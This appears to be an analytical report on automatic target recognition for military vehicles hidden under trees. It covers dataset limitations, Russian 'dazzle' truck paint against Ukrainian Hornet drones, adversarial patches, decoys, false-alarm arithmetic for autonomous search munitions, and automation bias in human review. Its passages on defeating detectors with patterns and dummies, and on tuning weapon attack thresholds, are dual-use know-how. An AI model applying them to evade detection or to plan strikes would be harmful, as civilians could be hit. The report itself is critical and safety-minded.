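Shaya's paper is a preprint by one author, who used a single training method for each of the two main networks, though the code is public. The images are a more serious limitation for hidden targets. The radar's waves are 2 to 3 centimetres long, too short to get through a canopy, so the results don't measure recognition under foliage. The ATRNet-STAR vehicles are all civilian. Woodland makes up only 5% of the images from new scenes and includes 11 of the 40 vehicle types. Each image is a small crop around a vehicle, as if a detector had already found it, so the tests include no false alarms from rocks or trunks.

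The 22.8% figure is therefore unsuitable as an estimate for tanks under trees. The experiments do show that a high score on images from one place is poor evidence of how a network will perform in another. Foliage probably makes this worse. Trees hide part of the vehicle but leave its surroundings in the image, so a larger share of the network's input has nothing to do with the vehicle.

Suppose an army trains a network on tanks parked in a pine wood and trucks parked in a birch wood. The network could score 99% on more images from the same two woods by telling pine from birch. If the ten square kilometres with the forestry machine and the family car were all pine, the network would tend to call both tanks.

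Surroundings can also be useful evidence. Vehicles leave tracks and rarely park in swamps, and a human analyst would take both facts into account. Surroundings become a problem when they predict the vehicle type only at the place where the training images were taken.

Change detection with long-wave radar might suffer less from shortcuts of this kind. Subtracting an earlier image removes much of the fixed background, such as trees, so a network given only the difference could learn less from it. This is a guess, since Shaya tested only single images at short wavelengths.

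### Do the proposed cures work in new scenes?

The simplest way to keep the network from relying on the surroundings is segmentation, which separates the vehicle from its background. Shaya's vehicle-only images are a rough version of this, and they raised accuracy in the woodland scene from 20.0% to 23.9%. The gain over all three new scenes was larger, but the network was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

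Cropping an image to the vehicle's precise outline would remove more of the ground than cropping it to a square. The outlines that Li and colleagues used for MSTAR came from three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles, and even these didn't always match the radar images. For an unknown vehicle under branches, the software would have to find the outline itself, and a mistake could cut off the gun or the turret. Researchers also crop MSTAR images to squares of different sizes. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf criticise this practice because some of the squares still include background and the results are hard to compare.

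Engineers could instead paste each vehicle onto many different backgrounds during training, so that no background predicts the type. Some such method is needed, because a study by Geng and colleagues, cited by Shaya, found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when the test images had different clutter. Shaya leaves pasting to later work and gives no result for it in new scenes.

Images made by pasting a vehicle onto a new background are also physically inaccurate. Some of the radar signal bounces between the vehicle and the ground beside it, so a vehicle cut from one field may keep traces of that field. The new background doesn't reproduce the effect of leaves above the vehicle either.

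Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, try to reduce a network's reliance on the background by adding a second network that weights the first one's internal features. The weights are meant to strengthen features that come from the vehicle and suppress those that come from the background. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised the accuracy of a common network, VGG16, from 92.8% to 98.6%. On versions of the T-72 tank other than the one in the training images, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.0%.

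They also tested VGG16 at a depression angle of 30 degrees after training it at 17 degrees, and accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.4%. Even the lower figure is far above the 57% that Shaya found for a similar difference in angle, but this test had only four vehicle types, all quite different from one another.

All of these tests use MSTAR, so they don't show whether the method would help in a new scene. There is reason to doubt that it would, because training adjusts the second network only to name the training images better, without any information about which pixels belong to the vehicle. Since the grass in MSTAR helps to name the vehicle, the second network could well give features of the grass a high weight.

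Engineers could fill gaps in an image library with simulated radar images, which can show any vehicle on any ground at any angle. One public set pairs simulated images with real ones from the MSTAR flights, but a good score on it wouldn't show how well a network performs on new ground. Shaya warns that simulated and measured images differ and that the difference would need its own controls. If an army had real images of its own vehicles but only simulated ones of the enemy's, a network trained on both could learn to tell real images from simulated ones. Every image in the field is real, so the network would tend to report enemy vehicles as friendly.

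## Decoys, camouflage and paint meant to mislead the software

Forests mislead recognition software, and opponents can also mislead it deliberately. A crew may throw a net over a truck so that the software reports nothing, or make the truck look like a farm vehicle so that the software finds it but labels it harmless. An opponent may also put up a dummy truck to make the software report a target and, preferably, to draw a missile.

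Hiding a vehicle makes the software miss it, and disguising it makes the software misclassify it, which amounts to a miss if the system reports only military types. Both lower the probability of detection. Dummies cause false alarms, which lower precision, so an army that measures only how many real vehicles its software finds won't notice their effect.

### The striped trucks and the Hornet

Photographs of Russian army trucks painted with bold black and white stripes appeared at the end of May 2026. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a report of 30 May on one of the trucks, a KamAZ. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two makes of truck and two patterns, roughly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covers even the wheels and tyres. It resembles the "dazzle" paint that the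 Royal Navy introduced in 1917 to make a ship's range and course harder for submarine crews to judge.

Analysts infer that the new version is meant to mislead the software in Ukrainian drones, particularly the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000 and is used against supply trucks far behind the front. Forsal's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026) relays a German journalist's account of how the Hornet works, based on footage that a Ukrainian unit released. The software marks possible targets in green on the operator's video. The operator picks one, which turns red, and the drone flies itself into it. The software can reportedly distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones.

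That would be a combination of cueing and lock-on, but some experts say the Hornet can do more. In Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto targets as they find them. But a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. If a person picks every target, the stripes can only help by keeping the green mark off the truck, whereas if the drone picks, they could affect whether it attacks.

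The campaign is large, but the available counts don't show how well the software works. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, recorded 41 medium-range strikes in January 2026 and 115 in March, according to Forsal. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) claims that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September. These figures cover different months and count different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a hit rate.

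### Does the paint work?

Two engineers think paint might mislead the software. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training images would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes a truck look different from the images the classifier learned from, and that it may be more effective than many people realise.

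Others scorn the stripes. A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", whatever the Russians paint. Russian military bloggers also have doubts. One, quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, wrote that the stripes could help only if the trucks drove in a herd of zebras.

Part of this disagreement is about which software the paint has to fool. The War Zone assumes the paint is meant to prevent detection while the drone searches. The bloggers were discussing the final approach, when tracking software compares each new frame with a stored picture of the target. This software doesn't need to identify the object as a truck. Bold stripes might even make the truck easier to follow, since little else on the road looks like it.

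A proper test would run the same software on images of striped and plain trucks, taken on the same roads in the same light, and count how many of each it detected. None of these accounts cites such a test, and The War Zone says the stripes' effectiveness remains to be seen. Strike videos can't replace a test like this because they don't show the trucks that drones overlooked.

The evidence is slightly better for an older trick, covering parked bombers with old tyres, which Russia began doing in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. She gave no error rate, but she was describing the effect on models and not just Russia's intentions.

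### Why a pattern can mislead a classifier

A classifier's score for a vehicle type combines small contributions from all over the image. If a pattern changed each of an image's 16,384 pixels so that each change lowered the "tank" score by 0.0002, the score would fall by about 3.3 points in total. The tank in the open in the earlier example scored 5 as a tank and 3 as a carrier, so this fall would make the network classify it as a carrier. A person might hardly notice the change, because people don't recognise tanks by adding up pixels. Real networks respond to small changes roughly as if they added up pixels, though their full calculation is more complex.

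Researchers call a pattern adversarial if someone has calculated it to push the score in a chosen direction. An Economist article, republished in Spanish by Infobae, describes a plastic turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017 with a shell pattern that led a computer to classify the turtle as a rifle.

No public report suggests that anyone calculated the pattern of the stripes on the trucks. If the stripes work, it is probably because they are unfamiliar to the software. Designing the software to reject unfamiliar objects wouldn't necessarily help, because the driver of a striped truck wants the software to reject it.

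### Tests with printed patterns on cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) placed printed, calculated patterns on the roofs of three real cars or on the ground around them, then filmed from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell by 25% to 80% in their results table, though they give a maximum of 85% in the text.

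A fall in confidence causes a miss only if the score drops below the system's reporting threshold. One car's score dropped from 0.914 to 0.288, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped reporting it. The same system would still have reported the car after a 25% cut, which would have left its score at about 0.69.

The results also depended heavily on the setting. With a pattern on its roof, the white car lost 72% of its score when parked in the sun on the street, but only 25% in the sun in the car park. Du and colleagues had calculated a separate pattern for each place, and the camera height also differed, so the cause isn't clear. Patterns around the car did better than patterns on the roof in digital tests, in which a computer pasted the patterns into photographs, but worse outdoors.

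These conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues knew everything about the detector and used photographs of the same two places to calculate the patterns. An army would rarely know an enemy drone's detector that well unless it had captured one of the drones and extracted the software.

The random patterns that they used for comparison are closer to a truck with hand-painted stripes. In the digital tests, random patterns on car roofs cut confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the calculated ones. So an arbitrary pattern can have some effect, at least on a screen. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found something similar with the same type of detector. Its average precision was 56% on plain cars, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with a calculated one.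 Simulated bad weather alone reduced it to 34%. (The outdoor results in their paper are those of Du and colleagues, so they don't amount to a second field test.)

Full-size tests of patterns that cover a whole vehicle are harder to arrange. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its designs physically on 1:24 scale model cars.

None of this shows how well a pattern would work under trees. Woo and Lee say their analysis leaves out partial covering by trees. Leaves would hide most of the pattern and most of the truck. This might weaken a calculated pattern, but it would also leave the detector less of the truck to recognise.

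### Thermal cameras, people and retraining

Paint changes a vehicle's colour, but a thermal camera records heat. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted in Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), says an operator using a thermal camera might not even notice zebra stripes painted on a truck. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the effect depends on how a drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. If a truck has cooled overnight, the drone may also have to rely on its ordinary camera, which the paint could affect. A coat of paint has a negligible effect on long-wave radar, whose waves are several metres long.

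The stripes make the trucks far more conspicuous to people, as The War Zone points out. This drawback matters only if someone is watching the video, and according to RFE/RL, the way the Hornet works could let one operator oversee several drones at once. An operator who relies on green marks to decide which video to watch could miss a truck that anyone watching the right one would have spotted.

Engineers can also retrain the software. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and engineers would have to retrain it again. The swirls may already be the first such change. The War Zone notes, however, that nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes, so a drone could learn to look for them, and the paint would then make the trucks easier to find.

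To retrain a drone's software, engineers most need images of the trucks it failed to mark. These are also the images they are least likely to collect unless a person goes through the unmarked video.

### Dummy vehicles

Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. A flat outline has no height for a laser scanner to measure and no engine heat. A three-dimensional dummy can be more convincing, especially under trees, where sensors record little detail of real vehicles. Change detection wouldn't filter out a newly placed dummy, because the dummy is a new object.

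The effect of dummies on precision can be calculated for the ten-square-kilometre wood with five military vehicles, assuming the opponent adds ten dummies and the software reports them as readily as it does real vehicles. The other counts are the invented ones from the first threshold table.

| Threshold | Real vehicles reported (of 5) | Dummies reported (of 10) | Other false reports | Precision without dummies | Precision with dummies |
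|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 67% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 43% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 10% | 8% |

Dummies worsen performance most at the strictest setting. A high threshold removes rocks and log piles because they score low, but a good dummy scores high enough to pass. An army would want this setting for a weapon that attacks without further checks, so dummies do the most harm where a false alarm is most serious. The probability of detection is unchanged in every row.

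Dummies can also inflate the number of successes. A burning dummy may look much like a burning truck from the air, and only an inspection on the ground would show which it was. Lrytas reports that an open-source group identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but gives no figure for real trucks confirmed destroyed. The same mistake could get into the software's training data. Brown says the Hornet's makers trained it on thousands of hours of war footage. If such footage included dummies labelled as trucks, a network trained on it would learn to classify dummies as trucks.

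### How long an error rate stays valid

Unlike foliage, an opponent can respond to an army's test of its software, or simply to the loss of trucks, by choosing conditions that the test didn't include.

If software finds 80% of 1,000 ordinary trucks in a test, the usual margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which trucks were tested, but not for someone repainting the trucks afterward. Testing another 10,000 ordinary trucks wouldn't show how well the software finds repainted ones.

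The system's reliability also depends on how quickly it can be retrained. In an invented example, the software finds 80% of trucks in familiar paint and 30% in a new pattern, and the opponent introduces a new pattern every eight weeks. If retraining takes three weeks and restores the 80% rate, the software finds 61% of trucks on average. If it takes six weeks, the average is about 43%. The original test, on familiar paint, gives 80% in both cases.

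Brave1's spokesman told The Economist that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia. That may be true, but he gave RFE/RL no specifics, and outsiders have no figures to check it against.

### Civilian vehicles that look odd

Retraining a model to accept strange-looking trucks as military can put civilians at risk. De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. Ukraine's drones have destroyed some trucks on roads that civilians also use.

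If every striped vehicle in the new training images is a Russian army truck, the system can learn to treat stripes as a sign that a vehicle is military. Marijan, an expert, says in a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Some civilian cars look even more like the trucks, because carmakers cover new models in similar black and white patterns when testing them on European roads, as iDNES.cz notes.

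Engineers could lower this risk by adding pictures of striped and brightly decorated civilian vehicles to the training set. They would also need to check how many civilian vehicles the new version flags, because a version that finds more striped trucks can also raise more false alarms. On a road with 20 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, the old version might flag 16 of the trucks and 5 of the civilian vehicles. If the retrained version flags 19 trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, it finds more of the trucks, but its precision (the share of flagged vehicles that are military trucks) falls from 76% to 49%.

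Military trucks disguised as civilian ones would create a worse problem than stripes. To catch them, engineers would have to teach the software that a vehicle that looks civilian may be a target, even though almost all such vehicles really are civilian.

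## How false alarm rates turn into attacks on the wrong object

Even without decoys, most of a system's alarms can be false because the forest contains few targets. Suppose a forest of 100 square kilometres contains five military vehicles. The software detects 90% of vehicles and raises 0.5 false alarms per square kilometre, a rate in the range the Swedish long-wave radar achieved with change detection. On average, it produces 4.5 true alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 4.5 out of 54.5, or about 8%.

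The general formula is

precision = P × N / (P × N + F × A)

where P is the probability of detection, N the number of targets, F the false alarm rate and A the area searched.

Precision is therefore much higher at a test site with many targets. The baseline detector's precision on the 24 Swedish images was 86%, but that site had about 80 times as many vehicles per square kilometre as the hypothetical forest. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the detector would make about 5 true reports and 67 false ones in the forest, a precision of 7%.

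Detecting more of the vehicles would raise precision only slightly. Finding all five would raise it from 8% to 9%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives a similar example for software that looks for damaged structures. When damage is rare and the software wrongly flags 5% of undamaged structures, raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% increases precision from 1.92% to 1.96%.

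Raising the threshold may help less than expected. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses alerts about people, points out that precision can improve slowly or level off because a stricter threshold also misses more real targets.

The rarity of targets can change which of two systems is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are artificial, a single detector has a precision of 57% and a combination of several detectors only 13%, because the combination produces 9.4 times as many false positives. Without this calculation, a user would conclude from the paper's main results that the combination is better.

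### Adding a classifier

Suppose a classifier now checks every report from the hypothetical forest and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 4.05 true reports and 2.5 false ones, a precision of 62%. This is a large improvement, but more than a third of the remaining reports are still false.

If the forest has only 0.5 vehicles on average (for example, one vehicle in every second search), true reports fall to 0.405 while false ones stay at 2.5. Precision drops to 14%, even though the software is as good as before.

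To reach 90% precision where there are five vehicles per 100 square kilometres, the whole system could accept only 0.45 false objects in the same area. With 0.5 vehicles per 100 square kilometres, it could accept only 0.045, or one in about 2,200 square kilometres. An army rarely knows how many vehicles are under the trees, which is usually why it is searching, so it can only calculate precision for a range of plausible numbers.

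### When both stages make the same mistake

The figure of 2.5 false reports is 50 multiplied by 5%. This assumes the classifier is wrong as often on objects the detector flagged by mistake as on the false objects in its own test. The assumption may be close enough if the two stages make mistakes for unrelated reasons.

Both the detector and the classifier can mistake a forestry machine for a target because it resembles a truck. Suppose 5 of the 50 false reports in the hypothetical forest are such machines, and the classifier accepts 80% of them but only 5% of the other 45, which are rocks and trunks. On average, the remaining false reports are then 4 machines, any of which may have a driver, and 2.25 rocks and trunks, so precision is 39% instead of 62%.

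Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, works through a milder case. A weapon falsely accepts 5% of one kind of harmless object, 10% of a second and 20% of a third. These make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the harmless objects, so it accepts 10% overall. An object that one weapon has accepted is more likely than average to be of the third kind, which raises the chance that a second weapon also accepts it to 14.5%. Both weapons are therefore wrong about 1.45 harmless objects in 100, rather than the 1 in 100 given by multiplying 10% by 10%.

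The same problem affects combining several classifiers. Leap (2004), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation, Autocorrelation, and Sample Size*, notes that many methods for combining classifiers assume they are independent, although they often work from similar information. A classifier adds less the more it depends on another. This also applies to repeated looks by a single classifier, so ten video frames of a tractor, all labelled "tank", may be little better evidence than one.

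Jacques recommends different approach paths because looking from another direction can help. A second view might rule out a tree trunk that looked like a vehicle from one side, but it is less likely to rule out a tractor that looks like a military truck from every side.

### A weapon that attacks the first object it accepts

Someone reviewing a list of reports can discard the bad ones. But a weapon that attacks without human approval and destroys itself in the attack acts only on the first report it accepts.

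Let τ be the number of real targets it would accept per square kilometre and α the number of false ones. If both are scattered at random, the chance that it has accepted nothing after searching an area a is exp(−(τ + α)a). The chance that it then accepts a real target in the next small piece of ground, da, is τ da. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole search area A gives

chance of attacking a real target = τ/(τ + α) × (1 − exp(−(τ + α)A))

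The first factor is the chance that the object is a real target, given that the weapon attacks, which is the same as precision. The second is the chance that the weapon attacks anything. The chance of attacking a false target has the same form, with α instead of τ in the numerator.

In the hypothetical forest with five vehicles and independent errors, τ is 0.0405 and α is 0.025, so the fraction τ/(τ + α) is 0.618. For one weapon searching all 100 square kilometres, (τ + α)A is 6.55, so the weapon almost certainly attacks something. The table gives the results for this search.

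| Average number of vehicles present | Attacks a real vehicle | Attacks something else | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.7% | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 13.2% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 91.8% | 8.2% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because if intelligence is out of date and the vehicles have gone, the weapon nearly always attacks something else. Without the classifier, α would be 0.5, and the weapon would attack the wrong object 92% of the time even with five vehicles present.

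Searching a smaller area reduces both wrong and correct attacks. With five vehicles per 100 square kilometres, searching only 10 square kilometres lowers the chance of a wrong attack from 38% to 18%, but it also lowers the chance of a correct one from 62% to 30%. An attacked object is no more likely to be a real target unless targets are more common in the smaller area.

The formula also assumes that the vehicles are scattered, but real ones often park together. If all five are in one clearing, the first attack is correct only if the weapon reaches that clearing before it accepts a false target. Once there, it will almost certainly accept at least one of the five, so Jacques's formula for a single target, (1 − exp(−αA)) / (αA), is a good enough approximation. It gives a 37% chance of a correct first attack. A long list of reports from the same forest would still have a precision of 62%, so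 someone who knew only the precision would greatly overestimate that chance.

### The Air Force studies

Jacques taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school. In the 2000s, the school published a series of studies of these weapons, which it called wide-area search munitions. The studies are mathematical models and simulations, so they don't measure how often any real weapon hit the wrong object.

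Jacques calls α the false target attack rate and writes that earlier analyses found it to be the most critical factor in whether such weapons succeed. For one target in 50 square kilometres, success starts to fall rapidly once α exceeds about 0.01 per square kilometre. The hypothetical system's rate of 0.025 is already above that. The rate also depends on the place and the target as much as on the software. In Jacques's example, it would be much lower for a missile launcher in a desert than for a command van near a motorway junction.

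One proposed remedy was to have a second munition confirm each target before either attacked. In Jacques's simulations with a false target attack rate of 0.05 and a warhead that destroys its target half the time, this raised the success rate from 14% to 38%. With a rate of 0.005 and a warhead that works 80% of the time, it lowered success slightly, from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected the real target. Dunkel's *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002) simulated groups of eight and found much the same pattern, with confirmation reducing kills somewhat when the rate was below 0.005 and beginning to help as the rate rose.

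Jacques treats the two munitions' errors as independent in this comparison, but says this isn't strictly valid and expects them to be strongly correlated when the munitions fly the same path. The gain from 14% to 38% is therefore probably too optimistic for a forest where the objects most likely to be mistaken for targets are trucks and tractors.

With more than one weapon, the risk can also be stated as an expected number of attacks on the wrong object. If eight weapons divide the hypothetical forest equally between them, they will attack an average of 2.8 real vehicles and 1.7 other objects. If the forest contains an average of only 0.5 vehicles, they will attack an average of 0.3 real vehicles and 2.1 other objects.

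### What the weapon hits instead

These models mostly count a false attack as a wasted weapon. That is reasonable for an attack on a boulder, which wastes money and a chance to hit something else but is usually harmless otherwise. An attack on a decoy also wastes a weapon, and it gives the opponent a reason to build more decoys.

An attack on a civilian vehicle can kill the people in it. People sheltering under trees, such as refugees or loggers waiting out the rain, may be at even greater risk if they have a car, a fire and a tarpaulin, which together could resemble a small military camp. Friendly forces are also at risk because they may drive the same model of truck as the enemy, and even a perfect classifier would then give both trucks the same label.

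The overall false alarm rate counts all of these equally. The two invented systems below each accept 2.5 false objects per 100 square kilometres.

| Accepted by mistake, per 100 km² | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ground, rocks and trunks | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| Decoys | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| People sheltering | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Friendly vehicles | 0.01 | 0.20 |
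| Total | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With five vehicles present, systems A and B both have a precision of 62% and attack the wrong object first 38% of the time. But system A's first attack hits something in the last three groups 1.5% of the time, compared with 24% for system B.

A developer could lower the overall false alarm rate while making the system more dangerous. If an update to system A halved the false alarms from rocks and trunks but tripled the number of civilian vehicles accepted as targets, the overall rate would fall from 2.5 to about 1.6 and precision would rise from 62% to 72%.

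Jacques's method can count each kind of harmless object separately. It multiplies the number of each kind per square kilometre by the chance that the weapon accepts one, then adds up the results. Jacques notes that listing several kinds makes it possible to estimate the expected harm to civilian vehicles. The method can also be used to estimate the effect of moving the same software to a busier forest. Software that accepts 4% of civilian vehicles would account for system A's 0.08 in a forest with two such vehicles per square kilometre, and for system B's 1.2 in a forest with thirty.

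Some harm doesn't appear in any of these rows. If a weapon hits a real military truck and kills a family sheltering beside it, the attack counts as a success in every formula above.

### Weighing wrong attacks against missed targets

Missing a target can also kill people. A tank the software overlooks may fire on a convoy an hour later, so a system that never attacks isn't necessarily the most humane. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends measuring precision where false positives have severe consequences, and recall (the probability of detection) where misses do. By that standard, software that warns a convoy about possible ambushes should miss very little.

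According to decision theory, if a wrong attack is k times as bad as a missed target, attacking makes sense only when the probability that the object is a real target exceeds k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 90% if a wrong attack is nine times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. An army that lets the hypothetical weapon attack at 62% precision is therefore treating a wrong attack as at most 1.6 times as bad as a miss. At 14% precision, the army is treating a wrong attack as less than a sixth as bad as a miss. Some commanders might accept that ratio if the object wrongly attacked were a boulder, but few would if it were a bus.

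Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applied this kind of reasoning to identifying aircraft. The best label depends on the sensors, how common hostile aircraft are, and how harmful each error would be, with calling a friend hostile assumed to be the worst. Ralston uses three labels between "friend" and "hostile", and generally only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. A doubtful aircraft can be given one of the three middle labels, which does much less harm if it is wrong. Mindrup, in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation*, similarly lets a system decline to name an object and includes this option when weighing the harm of each decision.

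The penalties for each kind of error are hard to choose. Ralston describes them as subjective judgements by commanders, and *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) also says they are difficult to quantify. Ralston groups neutral aircraft with friendly ones, so errors involving an airliner and an allied fighter carry the same penalty. Dunkel's scoring formula gives two points for hitting a high-priority target, one point for a low-priority target, and minus one for anything else. A weapon system that hit one high-priority target and two school buses would score zero, the same as one that hit nothing. The formula was only a way to compare simulations, but it shows that a designer may choose such numbers for convenience.

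Limiting the chance of a wrong attack avoids having to assign a numerical penalty to it. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, maximise the chance of attacking a target while keeping the chance of attacking a false target below a cap. In one example with scattered targets, the best fixed threshold without a cap gives a 79% chance of attacking a target and a 16% chance of attacking something else. Capping the chance of a false target attack at 10% lowers the chance of attacking a target to 71%. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calls the curve that relates the two chances the weapon operating characteristic. It is like a ROC curve for the whole weapon and its mission instead of the software alone.

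Without a cap on wrong attacks, and if the threshold can change during the flight, the best plan for hitting a target is to become steadily less selective, until near the end the weapon attacks every object it encounters. Kish and colleagues call this "go for broke". The plan is best only because the goal counts a wrong attack as nothing more than the loss of the weapon, which is worth little once its flight is almost over.

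Searching less ground can also work better under the cap. In another example, the weapon has a rough position for one target but searches out to ten times the typical error in that position. With a fixed threshold and a cap of 20%, its chance of attacking the target is under 6%, compared with about 62% without a cap. The result is much better under the same cap if the weapon can switch off recognition beyond a certain distance, because most of the outer area contains only false targets.

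A cap is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and Kish and colleagues assume that planners know the density of targets and false targets from intelligence. In their example with the 10% cap, removing all the targets without changing the threshold raises the chance of a false attack to 19%, because no real target is there to use up the weapon first. The cap also applies to each weapon separately, so an army that launches 100 of them under a 10% cap should expect up to ten attacks on the wrong object, even if every estimate is right. The cap doesn't limit how many of those objects are civilian vehicles.

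## What a human check catches and what it misses

The weapon in those calculations attacks whatever its software accepts, and the obvious safeguard is to have a person look first. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The number of wrong attacks this prevents depends on how many false reports those humans reject.

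A reviewer is one more stage in the chain, with two error rates. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of false reports and 10% of true ones. The software in the hypothetical forest passed on 4.05 true reports and 2.5 false ones. About 3.6 true and 0.5 false reports remain after the review, so precision rises from 62% to 88%.

The effect is easier to follow in odds, meaning the number of true reports for each false one:

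odds after = odds before × (share of true reports kept / share of false reports kept)

Before the review, the odds that a report is true are 4.05 to 2.5, or 1.62. The reviewer keeps 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones, a ratio of 4.5, which multiplies the odds to about 7.3. A reviewer who accepts everything, or who rejects half of each kind, has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

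With the same reviewer, precision after the review is much lower, at 42%, when the forest holds an average of 0.5 vehicles instead of five. Even with five vehicles, reaching 99% precision would require a reviewer who rejected 98.5% of the false reports while keeping 90% of the true ones.

The reviewer also cannot recover a vehicle that the software never reported. Of the five vehicles in the forest, the software reports about four, and the reviewer confirms 3.6 on average. To find the vehicles the software missed, someone would have to search the unmarked images too.

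### When the reviewer sees the same blur

The 80% figure holds only if the reviewer can see something the software can't. If the evidence is a truck-sized blob of four cells in a long-wave radar image, there may be nothing more for the reviewer to see.

In the harsher version of the example, the software wrongly reported four forestry machines and 2.25 rocks and trunks as targets. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the rocks and trunks but only 20% of the machines, 3.65 false reports remain alongside 3.6 true ones. Precision rises from 39% before the review to 50% after it. Testing the reviewer on rocks alone would not have shown how few of the machines they reject.

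People also overlook things that software finds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that has applied AI to drone video and other imagery since 2017. During an early US raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. At that stage, though, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

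### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Two experiments measure it with nearly the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), participants use a set of defined features to decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country or an adversary. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares how people from the US Military Academy and the general public identify ten aircraft by wing taper, wing tip and tail.

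Participants give an answer, then receive advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice may be right or wrong, and they can change their answer. The experimenters also vary how much testing and training the adviser has supposedly had. Someone who drops a right answer after wrong advice from the AI has deferred to it too much. Comparing responses to the AI and the human analyst shows whether people would have deferred to any adviser.

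This design isolates the effect of advice well, but the task is easier than recognising targets in a forest. Participants have specified features to compare, while branches may hide all the useful features of a truck. Participants also commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas a soldier using aided target recognition usually sees the box and the label before forming an independent judgement.

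The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Of those that found it, five used online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts, and three more gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence. These add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them.

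The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice, which is mildly reassuring because soldiers have strong reasons to check it. But the survey also reports that harder tasks can increase automation bias, and identifying a vehicle through leaves is hard. Motivation is also of limited help to someone who has only a few seconds to look at four cells.

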